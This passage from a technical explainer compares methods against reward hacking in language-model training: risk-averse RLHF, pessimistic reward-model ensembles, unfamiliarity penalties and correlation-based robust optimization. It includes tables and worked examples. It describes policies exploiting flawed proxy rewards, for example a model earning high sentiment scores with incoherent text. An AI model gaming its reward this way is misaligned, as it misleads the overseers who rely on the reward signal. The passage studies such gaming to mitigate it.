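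The method starts as ordinary RLHF, training on every continuation in a batch. After this warm-up, it gradually discards the best-scoring continuations until it trains only on the worst 40% for movie reviews or the worst 20% for Wikipedia comments. Each continuation has its own randomly drawn prompt, so a low score can come from a hostile prompt as well as from bad luck in sampling. The "tail" in the results is the set of prompts that the classifier scored lowest, so it measures performance on hard prompts rather than the CVaR of the model's outputs.

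| Model and task | Hard prompts, ordinary RLHF | Hard prompts, risk-averse | All prompts, ordinary RLHF | All prompts, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, movie reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 | – | – |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia comments | 1.69 | 2.06 | – | – |
| GPT-2, web text | 2.44 | 2.83 | 4.29 | 4.58 |
| GPT-J, movie reviews | −1.51 | −1.11 | 1.01 | 1.24 |

The first two rows average three training runs, and the last two come from one run each. For GPT-2 on movie reviews, the standard deviations across runs were 0.37 and 0.51, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

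Risk aversion also raised the average, which is surprising because ordinary RLHF is supposed to maximize it. The risk-averse models may have optimized harder. In the earlier example with evenly spread scores and β at 0.2, an agent that maximizes CVaR at 5% reaches a higher average score than a risk-neutral one (0.90 against 0.81) but moves further from the base policy (1.56 nats against 0.65). Chaudhary and colleagues adjusted β to keep the divergence near a target, but after the warm-up they based this adjustment only on the low-scoring continuations, so the two kinds of model may have moved different distances overall.

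We can't tell from these results whether risk aversion helps when the reward is wrong. For both movie reviews and Wikipedia comments, the classifier that supplied the training reward also scored the finished models, so any errors in the classifier would affect the evaluation too.

One of the published samples suggests that the classifier can reward incoherent text. A prompt called a movie awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued that the acting "was fantastic and I loved", which scored 0.69, while the ordinary model's continuation scored −1.50. The task was to complete the review coherently, but the classifier measures only sentiment, so it can reward a continuation that contradicts the prompt. The ordinary model's text wasn't very coherent either. A positive continuation is most likely to be incoherent when the prompt is hostile, and risk-averse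 training concentrates on hostile prompts.

Chaudhary and colleagues also measured perplexity, which doesn't depend on the reward. It shows how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of real, positive reviews, so lower is better. GPT-2's perplexity was 44.3 after ordinary RLHF and 47.4 after risk-averse training. Lowering α from 40% to 20% raised the average sentiment score from 1.57 to 1.76 but raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. These increases in perplexity are small, but we would expect them if stronger risk aversion meant optimizing the same proxy harder.

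Liu and colleagues trained a single model that takes α as an input, so users can choose how cautious it is. The base model was Pythia-70M. They compared it with separate models trained by Chaudhary's method at five levels of α. The table shows the CVaR (higher is better) of two of those separate models, each tested at two levels of α.

| Task | Tested at 20%, trained at 10% | Tested at 20%, trained at 90% | Tested at 80%, trained at 10% | Tested at 80%, trained at 90% |
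|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers | 8.48 | 5.57 | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Positive movie reviews | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Civil web text | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.086 | −0.094 |

Training at 10% improved the worst fifth of answers in every task. It worsened results at the 80% level only for movie reviews, where the standard deviations were about 0.25. The single adjustable model performed about as well as the best separate model at each level. All these scores come from the task's own reward or cost model, so the evidence has the same gap as before.

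As a partial check, Liu and colleagues asked another language model, Gemma 4 31B, to rate the safety of the answers. It never preferred the untrained model in the task about harmful answers. But the comparison included only untrained and risk-averse models, so it shows that fine-tuning made the answers safer but not that risk aversion did. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking could explain some of the improvement. They suggest having people score several answers to each prompt and averaging the worst scores, which would measure the true CVaR directly.

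### Choosing the lowest score from several reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested the second kind of caution against an independent measure. Following Gao and colleagues, they used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model as the true objective and much smaller reward models as proxies. In some experiments they also reversed a random 25% of the gold model's preferences to imitate disagreement among human raters.

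Their ensembles contained five reward models, whose scores they combined in three ways:

- Mean optimization uses the average score.
- Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the average minus λ times the variance of the five scores.

In the two-reward example, penalizing variance has a similar effect to using the lowest score. If the two rewards for the exploit are 30 and −10, the average is 10 and the variance is 400, so even a λ of 0.1 reduces the score to −30.

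With best-of-N sampling and 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Neither pessimistic method overoptimized, even at N = 12,500. Mean optimization overoptimized with noisy labels but still beat the single models, so part of the ensemble's benefit comes from averaging out random errors, which requires no pessimism.

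In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic methods reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it by themselves. Adding a KL penalty with a β of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a β of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

Pessimism has an advantage over averaging only if the reward models disagree more about bad answers than about good ones. Suppose five models had independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 on every answer. The average score's error would have a standard deviation of 0.45 and the lowest score's 0.67, so the lowest score would be a noisier guide. Coste and colleagues found that disagreement did grow as the policy exploited the ensemble, which made it a useful warning in their experiments. With noisy labels, the variance of the five scores increased about 2.5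 times under mean optimization but only about 20% under the variance penalty.

The gold scores show that pessimism prevented a general decline in quality, but because they are averages, they don't show whether it also prevented rare, severe failures.

### When every reward model makes the same mistake

The main objection to ensembles is that their members may share errors. The five reward models in each ensemble had the same pretrained base and training data, and differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data.

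If each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, adding models reduces only the individual part. The table gives the standard deviation of the error in the average score when each model's own error has a standard deviation of 1.

| Shared part of the error variance | 5 models | 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 |

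Taking the lowest score doesn't help with the shared part either, because it raises every score by the same amount.

Shared errors among the five reward models are a likely explanation for the overoptimization that remained in reinforcement learning, but not the only one. Coste and colleagues argue that worst-case optimization avoids overoptimization as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the true reward. That would mean all five overestimated some of the answers that training found. But overoptimization can also happen without any overestimate. For example, the true reward could fall from 10 to 5 while the lowest score rises from 2 to 4.

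*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Eisenstein and co-authors, who state in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

One reply to the objection is that models trained on the same data need not make the same errors. All five ensemble members learned from the same reversed labels, yet the ensembles helped most when the labels were noisy. Random mistakes follow no pattern, so models with different seeds may fit them differently. But if human raters regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, every model trained on their choices can learn the same preference.

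Developers could make the members more different by varying their data, their pretrained bases or the people who supply the ratings. This would catch more exploits but could also reject more good answers, since a single low score is enough to reject an answer. Suppose each of five reward models misses half of all exploits and gives a low score to 5% of good answers. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss about 3% of exploits and reject about 23% of good answers. If their mistakes are identical, the rates stay at 50% and 5%.

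In 2023, Siththaranjan and co-authors proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each answer and the agent can optimize a lower quantile of it. If the distribution reflected disagreement among raters, optimizing the 10% quantile would ignore an objection raised by only one rater in twenty. This would cause fewer false alarms than optimizing the lowest score, but it would also miss an exploit that so few raters noticed.

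### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues used a single reward model and estimated how reliable its score was from how unusual the answer was. A reward model converts each answer into internal features before it computes a score. They trained a small network to reproduce those features on ordinary answers from the language model. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, and they subtracted a multiple of its squared error from the reward.

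They tested this on best-of-N sampling with Llama 3.2 3B. The true objective was correct answers, an independent measure that is more direct than a gold reward model. The network was trained only on answers to training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the N where each method did best and then at N = 512.

| Problems | Reward alone, best / N = 512 | Penalty alone, best / N = 512 | Reward minus penalty, best / N = 512 |
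|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 81.3 / 80.3 | 82.6 / 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 12.3 / 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 / 1.7 | 22.9 / 22.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, but the reward model added little once the penalty was applied. On the two harder sets, the best method was to ignore the reward and pick the most typical answer. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that unusual answers with high scores tend to be wrong, and weaker evidence that a pessimistic agent can still use the reward well.

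The right amount of caution was fairly easy to find on GSM8K. With N = 512, accuracy rose from 71.2% without the penalty to 81.0% with a penalty weight of 0.8, then fell to 79.8% when the penalty replaced the reward. Unexpectedly, larger networks gave slightly worse results. They reproduced the features more accurately, but they did so for unusual answers too, and so failed to flag them.

The penalty can work without detecting the actual mistake. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a word problem first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the penalty was high because the solution ignored the required answer format. A wrong answer in the usual format might have passed. Similarly, if the reward model missed a catastrophic error in an answer that otherwise looked ordinary, such as a fatal dose in routine medical advice, the penalty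 might miss it too.

### The worst reward that still correlates with the proxy

An agent can also consider every reward function that is consistent with a known fact about the true reward. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation r under the base policy. The agent then maximizes its average reward under the worst-case reward function that has that correlation with the proxy.

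Let u be the new policy's average proxy score, measured in standard deviations above the base policy's average. The distance between the policies is the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ (π(x) − π₀(x))²/π₀(x).

The lowest possible change in average true reward, in standard deviations of the true reward, is then

r × u − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − u²).

The formula follows from splitting the true reward into two parts. The first is r times the proxy, which contributes r × u. The second is uncorrelated with the proxy, and in the worst case it is lowest where the new policy does something more often than the base policy for reasons the proxy score doesn't explain. If the new policy does something the base policy never does, the true reward for it can be arbitrarily low, so the formula gives no guarantee.

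Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL divergence to a rare exploit. In the earlier power-law example, raising an outcome's probability from one in a billion to 1% gives a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

In the six-policy example, whether the agent adopts the rare exploit depends on r, the correlation the designer assumes between proxy and true reward. Suppose the ordinary policy is the base policy and produces the rare exploit's winning outcome once in a million runs. Switching to the rare exploit then gives a u of about 4.8 and a χ² of about 100. With the actual correlation of 0.75, the formula gives −2.2 standard deviations, or −20 points, which matches the true loss, from 7 to −13.1. But if the designer assumes a correlation of 0.9, the result is positive and the agent adopts the exploit. The result changes sign at a correlation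 of about 0.87.

The designer would have trouble measuring this correlation. The exploit would probably never appear in a sample of a few thousand runs. The proxy is exactly right about every run without the exploit, so the measured correlation would be 1 and the penalty would vanish. The designer therefore has to make a cautious guess about r, much as a risk-averse agent has to make a cautious guess about disasters missing from its data.

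The reliable exploit is easier to reject. It makes a one-in-a-million outcome happen every time, which gives a χ² of about a million, so any assumed correlation below 0.99999 is enough to reject it.

In five simulated environments, Liu, Sun and Zheng report higher worst-case returns than an earlier method called ORPO, which penalizes a similar divergence but uses a weaker bound. That comparison favors their method, because it was trained against the same kind of worst case. They also report higher and steadier average returns when they varied the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The second result is better evidence of robustness, though it still depends on the true reward being somewhat correlated with the proxy under the base policy.

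### Gains and losses for each kind of error

The two kinds of caution help with different errors.

| Error | CVaR with one reward | Lowest score from several rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Rare exploit | Removes the incentive to seek it | Helps if one reward gives it a low enough score |
| Reliable exploit | No protection | Helps if one reward gives it a low enough score |
| Missed catastrophe | No protection | Helps if one reward gives it a low enough score |
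| False alarm | Can reject a good policy | Can reject a good policy, and each added reward may cause more |

CVaR can resist rare exploits without recognizing them, because very high scores have little effect on it under a modest KL limit. None of the language-model experiments with CVaR tested this, because their rewards came from classifiers with no known jackpots and they didn't measure true value separately. The experiments with ensembles and unfamiliarity penalties did use separate measures, and they found real gains against answers that a reward model overrates. For an imperfect reward, the evidence for pessimism is therefore much stronger than the evidence for risk aversion over outcomes.

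Pessimism about the reward and risk aversion can also work together. Suppose the first reward gives a policy 9 in every run, but one run in 200 is a disaster that the second reward scores at −200. The lower of the two scores in each run averages 7.96, so a pessimistic but risk-neutral agent still prefers this policy to a careful one that always scores 6. The CVaR of the lower scores at 10% is −1.45, so an agent with both kinds of caution rejects it. Risk aversion gives a rare disaster more weight only if at least one of the rewards scores it as a disaster.

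The harm from false alarms is harder to assess because it depends on what else the agent could do. In the experiments above, a language model could usually replace a wrongly rejected answer with another good one, so the results probably understate the harm when an agent must give up a whole policy.

None of these experiments varied both the degree of risk aversion and the part of the scale where the reward is wrong. Liu and colleagues varied α but kept the same reward for each task. Zhang and colleagues compared errors at the two ends of the scale, but only for an agent that maximizes its average score.

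Their model still allows a rough comparison with the earlier risk-averse agent. The table gives win rates against the base policy when the proxy reverses the order of some answers. Both policies have a KL divergence of 1.56 nats, to separate the effect of risk aversion from that of harder optimization.

| Answers in reverse order | Risk-neutral | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 90.0% |
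| Best tenth | 90.7% | 90.0% |
| Best half | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Worst half | 92.2% | 90.0% |

Risk aversion helps a little when the proxy is wrong about the whole upper half and hurts a little otherwise. These small differences suggest that the degree of optimization matters more than the attitude to risk when errors only reorder answers. However, the model includes no catastrophes, and its proxy never gives an answer an extremely high score that it doesn't deserve.

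A direct experiment could use the gold-model design. Researchers would give a proxy known errors at the top or bottom of the scale, including a few severe failures with ordinary scores. They would then train policies at several values of α with equal divergence and compare the mean and CVaR of the gold scores. The gold model would have to give the severe failures low scores, or the evaluation would miss the same failures as the proxy.
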